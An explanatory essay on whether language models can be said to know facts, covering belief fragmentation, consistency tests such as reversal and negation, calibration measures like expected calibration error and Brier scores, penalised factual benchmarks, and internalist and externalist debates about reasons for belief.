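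People sometimes believe things that contradict one another without noticing. In *Logic for Equivocators*, the philosopher David Lewis recalls that he used to think Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. He explains that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. The street's direction belonged to one fragment, the railway's direction to another, and the belief that they were parallel to both. No fragment contained all three beliefs, so he never believed the contradiction. Once he put the beliefs together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

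So Lewis had been right that they were parallel. If he had good evidence for this, he presumably knew it all along, even though two of his other beliefs together ruled it out.

Fragments can also explain why recall depends on the question. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, imagines struggling to remember the full name of Matt LeBlanc's character in *Friends*, but confirming at once that it is Joey Tribbiani. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes this more generally as having information that is available for some purposes but not others. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn the idea into a decision theory that represents one mind by a family of credence functions, each for a different choice situation, and requires only local coherence.

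Lai also uses fragments to solve the preface paradox, arguing that an author who could keep all her claims in mind at once would have no reason to expect an error, just as the author of a two-claim book would have none. This seems wrong, because the chance of an error grows with the number of claims, however good the author's memory is. If each claim has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 98% for two claims but 13% for 200.

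Norby objects more generally, in *Against fragmentation*, that talk of fragments, as philosophers commonly use it, doesn't pick out anything psychologically real. This objection matters for evaluating language models, because anyone could explain away a wrong answer by inventing a fragment for it. Positing fragments is useful only if it predicts something. If a model gives one date whenever the question is in English and another whenever it is in German, describing it as having two fragments predicts its next answer. If its answers vary from run to run without a pattern, fragments have nothing to explain.

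Models tend to reject a contradiction when both halves appear together. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, judge whether sentences made sense. Overall, the models accepted flat contradictions, such as "The side gate is closed, but it isn't", less often than any other kind of sentence. A model could therefore resemble Lewis, asserting each half of a contradiction in a separate answer but rejecting the whole. But judging another speaker's sentence is easier than noticing a conflict among one's own answers.

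### Should a language model be consistent?

Thomas Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Are language models rational?* that whether norms of rationality apply to a language model depends on its training. Nobody calls a toaster irrational, because these norms don't apply to toasters.

Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that belief aims at truth, so a false belief is defective, while imagining something false is not. The internal states of a purely pre-trained model have the function of predicting text, and the text it learns from is full of contradictions, so a model that reproduces the contradictions is doing what it should. They conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs and that norms of coherence don't apply to it. People differ because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions.

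Post-training can change this if it rewards truthful answers, because the model's internal states then acquire the function of being true. Contradictory states can't all be true, so the model ought to avoid them. Hofweber and colleagues think training on text selected for its truth, or connecting a model to a camera, could have the same effect. They acknowledge that human raters reward what they *believe* to be true, which may be too loose a connection with the truth.

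They extend the argument to credences, which they define using the model's replies to "Is it the case that p?" If *a* is the probability of a reply that means yes and *d* is the probability of one that means no, the model's credence in p is *a*/(*a* + *d*). For example, a model that gives "yes" replies a probability of 0.72 and "no" replies 0.08 has a credence of 0.9 in p. Coherence requires the model's credences in p and in not-p to add up to 1.

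Credences in p and not-p should add up to 1, again because belief aims at truth. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in each. One of the two is true, so the ideal credences would be 1 in the true one and 0 in the other. Whichever is true, the model's squared errors sum to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would always give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so the incoherent pair is certain to be further from the truth. James Joyce proved a general version of this result in 1998. Models' credences don't always add up to 1, and *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) found that these failures were larger than the effects of rewording.

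A model that ought to be consistent may still contradict itself, either because it fails to aim at the truth or because it has learned the contradictions in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in a companion experiment by training a new model on text whose coherence they controlled. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, which they regard as largely favorable to the norms of coherence. But a model that merely imitated its text would presumably show the same pattern.

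Post-training does not guarantee more consistent answers. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that instruction-tuned Mistral models were no more coherent than their pre-trained versions, though following instructions is not the same as aiming at truth. People often break norms of consistency and still have beliefs. If those norms apply to a chatbot, its contradictions are faults, but they don't show that it knows nothing.

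### How the tests work

A rewording test needs questions with exactly the same meaning. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) instructs a model to identify one central proposition, then vary the wording, structure and length of the question without asking for anything new.

Negation tests pair a question with its opposite, so that the right answer changes from yes to no. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that a question beginning "Is it not correct that" can encourage a model to agree with the questioner. Pairing "Is it true that" with "Is it false that" is more neutral.

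To test implication, Ward and colleagues used sets of three statements, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". They counted a set only if the model accepted the first two, so a model's rejection of the third couldn't be explained by its not knowing that blackbirds are birds. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a common failure in which models don't combine two facts from separate documents.

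A reversal test starts with a fact, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The direct question is where Oasis first played, and the reverse question is which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the names doesn't always work. "Every poodle is a dog" does not imply that every dog is a poodle, so a model is right not to reverse the statement.

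### What recent models do

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" often could not answer questions that started from B. They called this the reversal curse. It is weaker in recent models but persists. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts that GPT-5 could complete in a context similar to the original, it recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when the question was reversed. Letting it reason before answering reduced the gap from nine percentage points to two.

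But in multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder for the models than direct ones. As in the Joey Tribbiani case, the information is there but one kind of question fails to bring it out. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this reading with a controlled study. The failures came from the order of words in training, not from misunderstanding how a relation reverses, and training on both orders nearly removed them. Reasoning doesn't always help as much as it helped GPT-5. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), models that reasoned got better at reversing facts from training, but they still did worse than when the fact was in the prompt.

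Negation causes more trouble. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases when a question was negated. In the rest, they gave the same answer to both versions, as if a chatbot named Cape Town both as the city where the garden is and as a city where it is not. Such a model may have misread the question by overlooking the word "not", rather than holding contradictory beliefs.

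For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four variants of each. In one question, the model must use the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining, and the fact that it is raining, to decide whether the ground is wet. One variant replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Another changes the question to whether it is *not* the case that the ground is *not* wet. A model passes only if it answers all five versions correctly.

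| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Gu and Chen ran these tests in April 2026, and developers have since released stronger models. The results also overstate how often the models contradicted themselves. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4's pass rate on the groups about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%, because it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 questions. That answer was wrong every time, but a model that declines to answer has not asserted the opposite. The same model passed 97.7% of the groups outside this category.

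Rewordings designed to cause errors can also make strong models fail. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write such rewordings while keeping each question's meaning. On questions GPT-5 had first answered correctly, a single rewording produced a wrong answer 4.5% to 9.9% of the time, depending on the question set and the version of the rewriting model. With five rewordings, at least one produced a wrong answer 11.9% to 26.0% of the time. For Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, the five-rewording figure reached 87%. GPT-5 probably got some of its original answers right by luck, so it would have missed some questions on a retest even without rewording.

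### Noise or contradiction?

It is tempting to say that a model knows a fact only if it answers every rewording correctly. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any wording of a question correctly and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets ten out of ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

The model fails this rule about two times in three, although no wording is especially hard for it. With 20 wordings, it passes only 12% of the time. A tester who adds more wordings will therefore find less "knowledge" in the same model.

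Suppose another model always answers nine of the wordings correctly and always gets the tenth wrong. Its average is also 90%, and it also fails the rule, but it has a stable conflict that the tester can investigate. Asking each wording 20 times would separate the two models, because the first would get about 18 right for every wording, while the second would get 20 right for nine wordings and none for the tenth. At temperature 0, repeating a question reveals little, so the tester needs several wordings of each type, such as several double negatives, to see whether the errors follow a pattern.

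Calderon and colleagues use a rule that tolerates occasional random errors. They ask two direct and two reverse questions about each fact, collect eight answers to each question, and count the fact as known if more than half of the answers to every question are right. A model with a 90% chance of getting each answer right would pass about 98% of the time, while a model that always fails one of the four questions would never pass.

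Errors are often not independent. In the results where a single rewording caused GPT-5 to make an error 9.9% of the time, independent errors would have produced at least one error across five rewordings for about 41% of questions. The actual figure was 26%, so the errors were concentrated on certain questions. GPT-5.4-mini, which scored low in Gu and Chen's test, also made more errors on some types of rewording than on others. It got 98.7% of the passive-voice variants right, but only 84.6% of the double negatives and 72.4% of the contrapositives.

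### Which demands apply to a single fact?

Non-contradiction is the condition most likely to be necessary for knowing a particular fact. If a chatbot regularly asserts, in the same setting, both that Kirstenbosch is in Cape Town and that it isn't, its answers don't show which it believes. An isolated slip or an answer to a misread question is not enough to rule out knowledge. If the chatbot's answer changes with the setting, it may still know the fact in one setting, and whoever attributes the knowledge should specify which.

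Knowledge requires only some stability, and how much depends on what the users need. The tester's choice of wordings also matters. A medical chatbot should handle ordinary wordings, but few patients will ask, "Is it not the case that it is not true that this drug is unsafe?" A model that fails on that question may still know that the drug is dangerous.

A system can know a fact but fail to draw a consequence from it, or fail to recall it when asked from the other direction. Both failures limit what the system can do with what it knows. Denying an obvious consequence is stronger evidence of ignorance, provided the tester has checked that the system accepts the linking fact. If a chatbot says that the Kirstenbosch garden is in Cape Town and that Cape Town is in South Africa, but repeatedly denies that Kirstenbosch is in South Africa, the tester has good reason to doubt that it knows where the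 garden is.

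## Must a knower be calibrated?

A chatbot can answer "Cape Town" however it is asked where Kirstenbosch is, and still report the wrong confidence in that answer. Almanac, the invented chatbot, reports 99% confidence in every answer, including the wrong ones. On the strict view, Almanac therefore doesn't know where Kirstenbosch is. Whether that verdict is fair depends partly on what a calibration test measures.

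### How to measure calibration

A tester asks a system many questions, records its confidence in each answer and marks the answers right or wrong. The tester then sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%. A *reliability diagram* plots the average confidence in each bin on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. For a perfectly calibrated system, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

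*Expected calibration error* (ECE) turns the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *N* is the number of answers and *n*ᵦ is the number in bin *b*. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers at 50% confidence, of which 50% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

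Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how answers are grouped into bins by confidence, because opposite errors in the same bin cancel out. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 60% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half at 80% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its ECE is 0.2 if the two halves are in separate bins, but 0 if they share a bin, because its average confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 70%.

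The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *p* in an answer and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and a system that always reports 50% gets 0.25. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

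Let *a* be the share of all answers that are right, and *a*ₖ the share that are right among the *n*ₖ answers given at confidence *p*ₖ. Then:

- *Calibration error* = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ)². It is 0 if confidence matches frequency at every level.
- *Resolution* = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *a*)². It is high if some confidence levels contain mostly right answers and others mostly wrong ones.
- *Uncertainty* = *a*(1 − *a*). It depends only on overall accuracy.

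### A calibrated guesser and an underconfident expert

Suppose a system is right on 60% of questions and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Now suppose an expert dates paintings correctly 99% of the time but always says she is 80% sure. She is badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.19, yet she seems to know the dates.

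Their Brier scores are:

- guesser: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- expert: 0.99 × 0.2² + 0.01 × 0.8² = 0.046

The table adds a third system, the sorter, which is also right on 60% of questions. It reports 90% confidence in half of its answers and 30% in the rest, and each figure matches how often the answers in that half are right.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
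|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Expert | 0.036 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| Sorter | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The guesser shows that calibration is not enough for knowing an answer. Anyone who knows their average accuracy can be perfectly calibrated by reporting it as their confidence in every answer. The sorter is no more accurate or better calibrated than the guesser, but it has a better claim to know the answers in its 90% group, because its confidence separates them from its other answers.

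The expert is a strong case against making calibration necessary for knowledge. Suppose she is a computer program, and a programmer adds a line of code that changes every "80%" to "99%". The program is now perfectly calibrated, but its answers and its reasons for them have not changed. If calibration were necessary for knowledge, the program would have come to know the dates of thousands of paintings because of that line. It seems more accurate to say that the program already knew the dates and that its users now have a better idea of how far to trust it.

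One objection is that someone who is only 80% sure of an answer doesn't really believe it, and knowledge requires belief. But this objection concerns belief rather than calibration, because it would equally rule out knowledge in a perfectly calibrated system that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence.

### Justified credence and knowing that one knows

Reliabilism offers a reason to require calibration. A reliabilist judges a process that produces outright beliefs by how many of them are true, but a credence of 0.8 is neither true nor false. Ramsey suggested comparing the credence with a frequency. If someone habitually expects yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, the best degree of belief is the proportion that are. In 2015, Jeff Dunn developed this idea into an account of reliability for degrees of belief. On such a theory, the expert's credence of 0.8 is unjustified because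 answers like hers are right 99% of the time. If knowing a date requires a justified credence in it, she doesn't know the date.

That last step is the weak one, because the expert's outright belief comes from a process that is right 99% of the time, which is all that simple reliabilism requires. She may be wrong about how sure to be and still be right about the painting and in a good position to judge it.

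The frequency theory also faces the generality problem. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions about capitals and founding dates, and the guesser is right on 90% of the first and 30% of the second. Its 60% confidence matches the frequency for the whole test but not for either subject. A defender of the theory can call its confidence about capitals unjustified only by comparing it with the frequency for capitals alone. Justified credence would then require some resolution as well as calibration over the whole test.

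Another argument for requiring calibration uses the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. If this is right, the expert can't know the dates without realising how good she is at dating paintings. Williamson argued against the principle in 2000 with an example about judging heights by eye. Suppose Ann looks at a distant tree that is 500 inches tall:

1. Ann knows that the tree isn't 1 inch tall.
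2. She can't distinguish heights an inch apart, and she knows this. So she knows that if the tree were 2 inches tall, she wouldn't know that it isn't 1 inch tall.
3. By the principle, she knows that she *does* know that it isn't 1 inch tall, so she can deduce that it isn't 2 inches tall.
4. Repeating the reasoning for each extra inch, she comes to "know" that the tree isn't 500 inches tall, which is false.

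Williamson blames the principle. A defender could instead blame the long chain of deductions, since small risks of error add up, as they do in the preface paradox. But reliabilists have a separate reason to reject the principle, because a process can be reliable even if the believer can't reliably tell that it is.

If the principle is false, calibration may still matter for *knowing that one knows*. The expert knows the dates but doesn't know that she knows them. This is a shortcoming in a system that has to decide when to search the web or ask a person, because it will check answers it already has if it is underconfident and skip checks it needs if it is overconfident. Calibration doesn't guarantee knowing that one knows, either. The lottery player who is 99.99% sure that her ticket will lose is perfectly calibrated, but if Pritchard is right, she doesn't know that it will lose, so she can't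 know that she knows.

### Can a listener learn from a speaker with uninformative confidence?

If a chatbot is right about capitals 99% of the time, a listener with good grounds to trust it on capitals can learn them from it, even if it reports the same confidence in everything. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey described a schoolteacher who is a devout creationist but teaches evolution accurately because that is her job. Her pupils seem to gain knowledge from her lessons because her statements are reliable, even though she doesn't believe them.

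A speaker who is right less often is harder to learn from. Suppose a chatbot has excellent sources for 700 of 1,000 answers and invents the other 300, all of them wrong, in the same confident tone. It may know the 700 answers. But a user who accepts whatever it writes would also have accepted an invented answer, and so doesn't gain knowledge even from a well-sourced one. The user needs some other way to tell the answers apart, such as checking the sources.

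Informative confidence therefore matters more for passing on knowledge than for having it. Someone who follows Craig in tying knowledge to good informants might not distinguish the two so sharply. An informant is of little use if nobody can recognise its good answers, so a follower of Craig might refuse to call this chatbot a knower at all.

### Does a model have a credence to measure?

The case of the expert assumes that she really is 80% sure. For a language model, a tester has to decide which number to treat as its credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean it literally. Researchers who want honest models need more than calibrated numbers, because a model could produce those by imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street consider it plausible, but not established,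 that models have credences. Even if models do have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not work.

The simplest way to measure a model's credence in a claim is to ask the model how confident it is. But the software samples each reply, so the reported figure may be 75% on one run and 90% on the next. Keeling and Street conclude that a reported figure is not a reliable sign of the model's credence.

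A tester can instead ask the question itself many times. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 runs, the tester infers a credence of about 0.95. The trouble is that the count depends on settings the tester chooses. A model computes a raw score *x* for each token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature *T*:

*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ/*T*) / Σ exp(*x*ᵢ/*T*)

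Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 75% and another 25% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the same scores give 90% and 10%, and at temperature 2 they give 63% and 37%. The weights are the same each time, so presumably the credence is too. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all tokens, including unlikely ones. This removes the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think the frequency of an answer reflects a degree of belief.

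The remaining method is to read the token probabilities directly, for example the probability of "yes" after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" But a credence is in a proposition, and many tokens can express agreement with it. Hofweber and colleagues' formula allows for this by counting every reply that means yes or no. Keeling and Street reject that kind of formula because it leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the proposition. It isn't clear how to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

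Random variation in a model's reports is not by itself a serious objection to asking for them. Bathroom scales that vary by a few hundred grams are still useful, especially if someone averages several readings. Keeling and Street accept that averaging reports might work, though they have doubts about resampling.

People can also have good reason to trust a measure because of what it predicts, before anyone can explain why it works. They used thermometers long before they had a good theory of heat. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* finds that stated probabilities help to predict a model's choices. This is a reason of the same kind to trust stated probabilities, and it partly supplies the rationale that Keeling and Street found missing in 2024.

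An auditor can also test a model's stated confidence without treating it as a credence. If the model is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence, a user can rely on that figure even if the model is imitating a careful person. This test doesn't help anyone who thinks knowledge requires a justified credence, since they still need to know what the model's credence is.

### Do a model's probabilities obey the probability axioms?

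If a model has a single credence in each proposition, different ways of measuring it should roughly agree, and its credences in related propositions should fit together. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested this in September 2026 on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model.

Each of the 160 test items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, one sentence might imply another, contradict it or do neither. The researchers asked separately for the probability that the label was X and the probability that it was not X. The two should add up to 1. They measured Qwen's probabilities both from its first token and by asking it to state them.

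| | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | Yes to both, of 480 pairs | No to both, of 480 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 1.05 | 47 | 10 |

The two Qwen results come from the same weights and questions, but their average errors are in opposite directions. At least one of the methods is therefore a poor measure of any credence the model has, which supports Keeling and Street.

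Such errors could lead to losses for a system that acts on its probabilities. Suppose it puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.7 and the chance of no rain at 0.6. It should then be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. If it buys both, it loses 30 cents whether or not it rains, because exactly one ticket pays out.

Coherent probabilities can still be badly calibrated. The expert's probabilities are coherent if she gives 0.8 to her date being right and 0.2 to its being wrong, whether or not she is well calibrated. But a coherence test can sometimes reveal a calibration error without showing which answers are correct. When Li and colleagues asked Jev about each of the three labels separately, it gave the statements an average probability of 0.38. Exactly one statement in three was true, so Jev was overconfident about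 the statements as a group, regardless of which ones were true.

Neither model is a leading chatbot, and the researchers turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning. They cite another study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1, so incoherence on this scale is not inevitable in language models.

### How training changes confidence

Early results were encouraging. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could assess their own answers.

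Kalai and colleagues explain why pre-training tends to produce calibration. Training adjusts a model to reduce a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the actual text. If the model systematically gave too little probability to the texts it rated as likely, raising all those probabilities would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the error. Post-training can have other goals, and GPT-4's calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests that one cause is human raters' preference for confident answers.

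Tests of stated confidence have often found the overconfidence this would predict. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral strongly tended to overstate their confidence, and that token probabilities only partly explained the confidence the models stated. They concluded that these models had no "internally coherent sense of confidence".

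Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report a worse result for four families of open-weight models, including Llama-3.1 and Qwen3. They measured how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 would mean that confidence carries no information, but the models scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so wrong answers usually received higher confidence than right ones. A listener who knew this could do better than chance by trusting the less confident answers. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, did better, scoring 0.757.

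The questions help to explain the reversal. Some were about plausible but invented things, such as a syndrome with a made-up name, and confidence was highest on these. The pattern may not hold for ordinary questions or for stronger models. But the difference between entropy and stated confidence suggests that a model can contain information about its own errors that it doesn't state.

Mason and Anand also prove that a model responding only to the question can't always be honest. If a user asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded, the model should answer if the study exists and decline if it doesn't, but the question is the same in both cases. The proof is correct but less damaging than it sounds, because it applies equally to a person answering from memory. Neither the person nor the model has to be right in every possible world, and the model's training gives it some evidence about which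 studies actually exist.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing partly to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pre-trained model to invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays. Post-training could teach the model to decline those questions, but benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" make guessing the better strategy. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gives partial credit for declining, and even it may score declining below an answer with minor errors.

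Their remedy is to tell the model what a mistake costs. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold. A model whose answer has probability *c* of being right can expect to score

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above 0 only if *c* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, at 75% it is 3, and at 90% it is 9. A model shows what they call *behavioral calibration* if it answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and declines otherwise. An auditor can test this without asking the model for any percentages.

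Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. The models responded to the stakes, declining more often as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. The models therefore acted overconfidently, whatever confidence they would have stated.

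They also tested a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers conflict. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard rank would have reason not to use it. When the instructions stated the penalty for mistakes, the precaution improved every model's score.

The same paper states that well-behaved models "should be poorly calibrated", which seems to conflict with all this. But it uses "calibrated" in a technical sense, to mean that a model's probabilities match the distribution of its training text. A model that declines to guess birthdays no longer matches that text, which is full of birthdays. It can still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense if the answers it does give are right as often as its confidence implies.

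### How the latest models do when wrong answers cost points

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions that penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0 when the benchmark launched in November 2025. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is probably larger than the scores suggest.

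Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, gets about 12% wrong, and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. So when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this proportion the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%.

Frequent wrong answers don't prove that a model is overconfident. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 even though its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

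The ranking of two models can depend on the penalty for wrong answers. An invented, cautious model that gets 65% right and has a hallucination rate of 4% would get about 1.4% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it would score about 64, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would give the cautious model about 52 and Fable −29, although Fable would presumably decline more questions if it were told about the higher penalty. Fable gives more right answers, but a user who can't check them may be better off with the cautious model.

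A low hallucination rate is not by itself evidence of knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of 0%.

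## Must a knower have reasons?

If a user asks a chatbot why it thinks Kirstenbosch is in Cape Town, it will usually give a reason, for example that the garden lies at the foot of Table Mountain. This is a good reason, but the chatbot may have written it only because the user asked. On the simple reliabilist account, the chatbot knew where the garden is even without the reason, because it reached its answer in a way that usually works. Many philosophers disagree, because they think a knower must have reasons it can use or state.

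### Right without any idea why

The classic case against reliabilism is Laurence BonJour's 1980 example of Norman, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* quotes. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects, but he has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day his clairvoyance gives him the true belief that the President is in New York City, but he has no evidence for it. BonJour judges that the belief is not justified, so Norman doesn't know where the President is.

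Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp is in a similar position. Mattey (2002), in *Chapter 7, Externalism and the Truth Connection*, describes a device in Truetemp's brain that measures the temperature and makes him believe the correct figure. Truetemp is unaware of the device and never looks into why he keeps thinking about the temperature. Lehrer accepts that Truetemp has correct information. But for Lehrer, knowledge means knowing *that* the information is correct, and Truetemp has never assessed the source of his information.

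BonJour and Lehrer are internalists about justification. Internalists hold that if two believers are alike on the inside, the same beliefs are justified for both. Some count as "inside" only what a believer can discover by reflection, while others include the believer's whole mental life. The acidity of a person's blood is inside the body, but neither group counts it among the person's reasons, because the person can't discover it by introspection. A language model's weights are inside the program in much the same way, so an internalist need not count them among the model's reasons.

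A model that recalls a fact without searching for it resembles Truetemp. Training adjusted the model's weights so that the right answer became probable, and the model usually can't identify the pages it learned the answer from. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the model's inclination to give the answer is its evidence, but Truetemp is also strongly inclined to believe that the temperature is a particular number, and Lehrer doesn't think this is enough for knowledge.

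The resemblance isn't perfect. Norman's belief seems unreasonable partly because people who think they are clairvoyant are usually wrong, whereas recalling facts is an ordinary ability that testers can measure. A model may also have learned from its training text how accurate language models are. Lehrer thinks people meet his requirement quite easily, by accepting that they are trustworthy and that this makes them reliable. A chatbot can also write that it is trustworthy, but its developer could have trained it to write that whether or not it is true.

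### Children, animals and forgotten evidence

Externalists reply that requiring reasons would exclude too many knowers. Small children learn a great deal from what adults tell them, long before they can assess whether an adult is reliable. Animals seem to know things without reflecting on their sources. Most people know that tigers are native to Asia but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* points out, can't remember how they learned it.

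Internalists can answer these cases by setting a low standard that children meet, or by holding that a person who has forgotten the source still has another reason, which is that she feels sure and such feelings have usually been right. The second answer leads to a problem that Alvin Goldman raised in 1999. Suppose Sally read in a reputable source that broccoli is healthy, while her neighbour read it in a disreputable one. Both have forgotten where they read it, and both now feel equally sure. If the feeling justifies Sally's belief, it also justifies her neighbour's, which apparently became justified only because he forgot how bad his evidence was. If the feeling justifies only hers, something outside their present states of mind makes the difference, as externalists hold.

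The same problem arises for language models. Imagine two models with identical weights, one trained on careful histories and the other on a forger's inventions that happen to be correct. They give the same answers, with the same probabilities and explanations. An internalist has to say that their answers are equally justified. An externalist can hold that only the first model's answers are justified, but an auditor who examined both models without the training text could not tell which was which.

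Some adults also seem to know things for reasons they can't identify. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan describes Nour, a young woman of Arab descent who leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist against Arabs. She can't point to anything he did, but he is racist, and she has unconsciously picked up subtle cues. Srinivasan concludes that Nour knows he is racist. Neither Nour nor Norman can state reasons for their belief, yet most readers probably judge Nour more favourably, perhaps because her belief responds to evidence while Norman's seems to come from nowhere. A model that recognises a forged signature but can't explain how is more like Nour than Norman.

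### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa proposed to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. *Animal knowledge* is a belief that is true because of the believer's competence. *Reflective knowledge* also requires the believer to judge competently that the belief meets this standard. *Stratified virtue epistemology* describes this as roughly the difference between knowing and knowing that you know. Norman, Truetemp and a model with good recall could all have animal knowledge without reflective knowledge.

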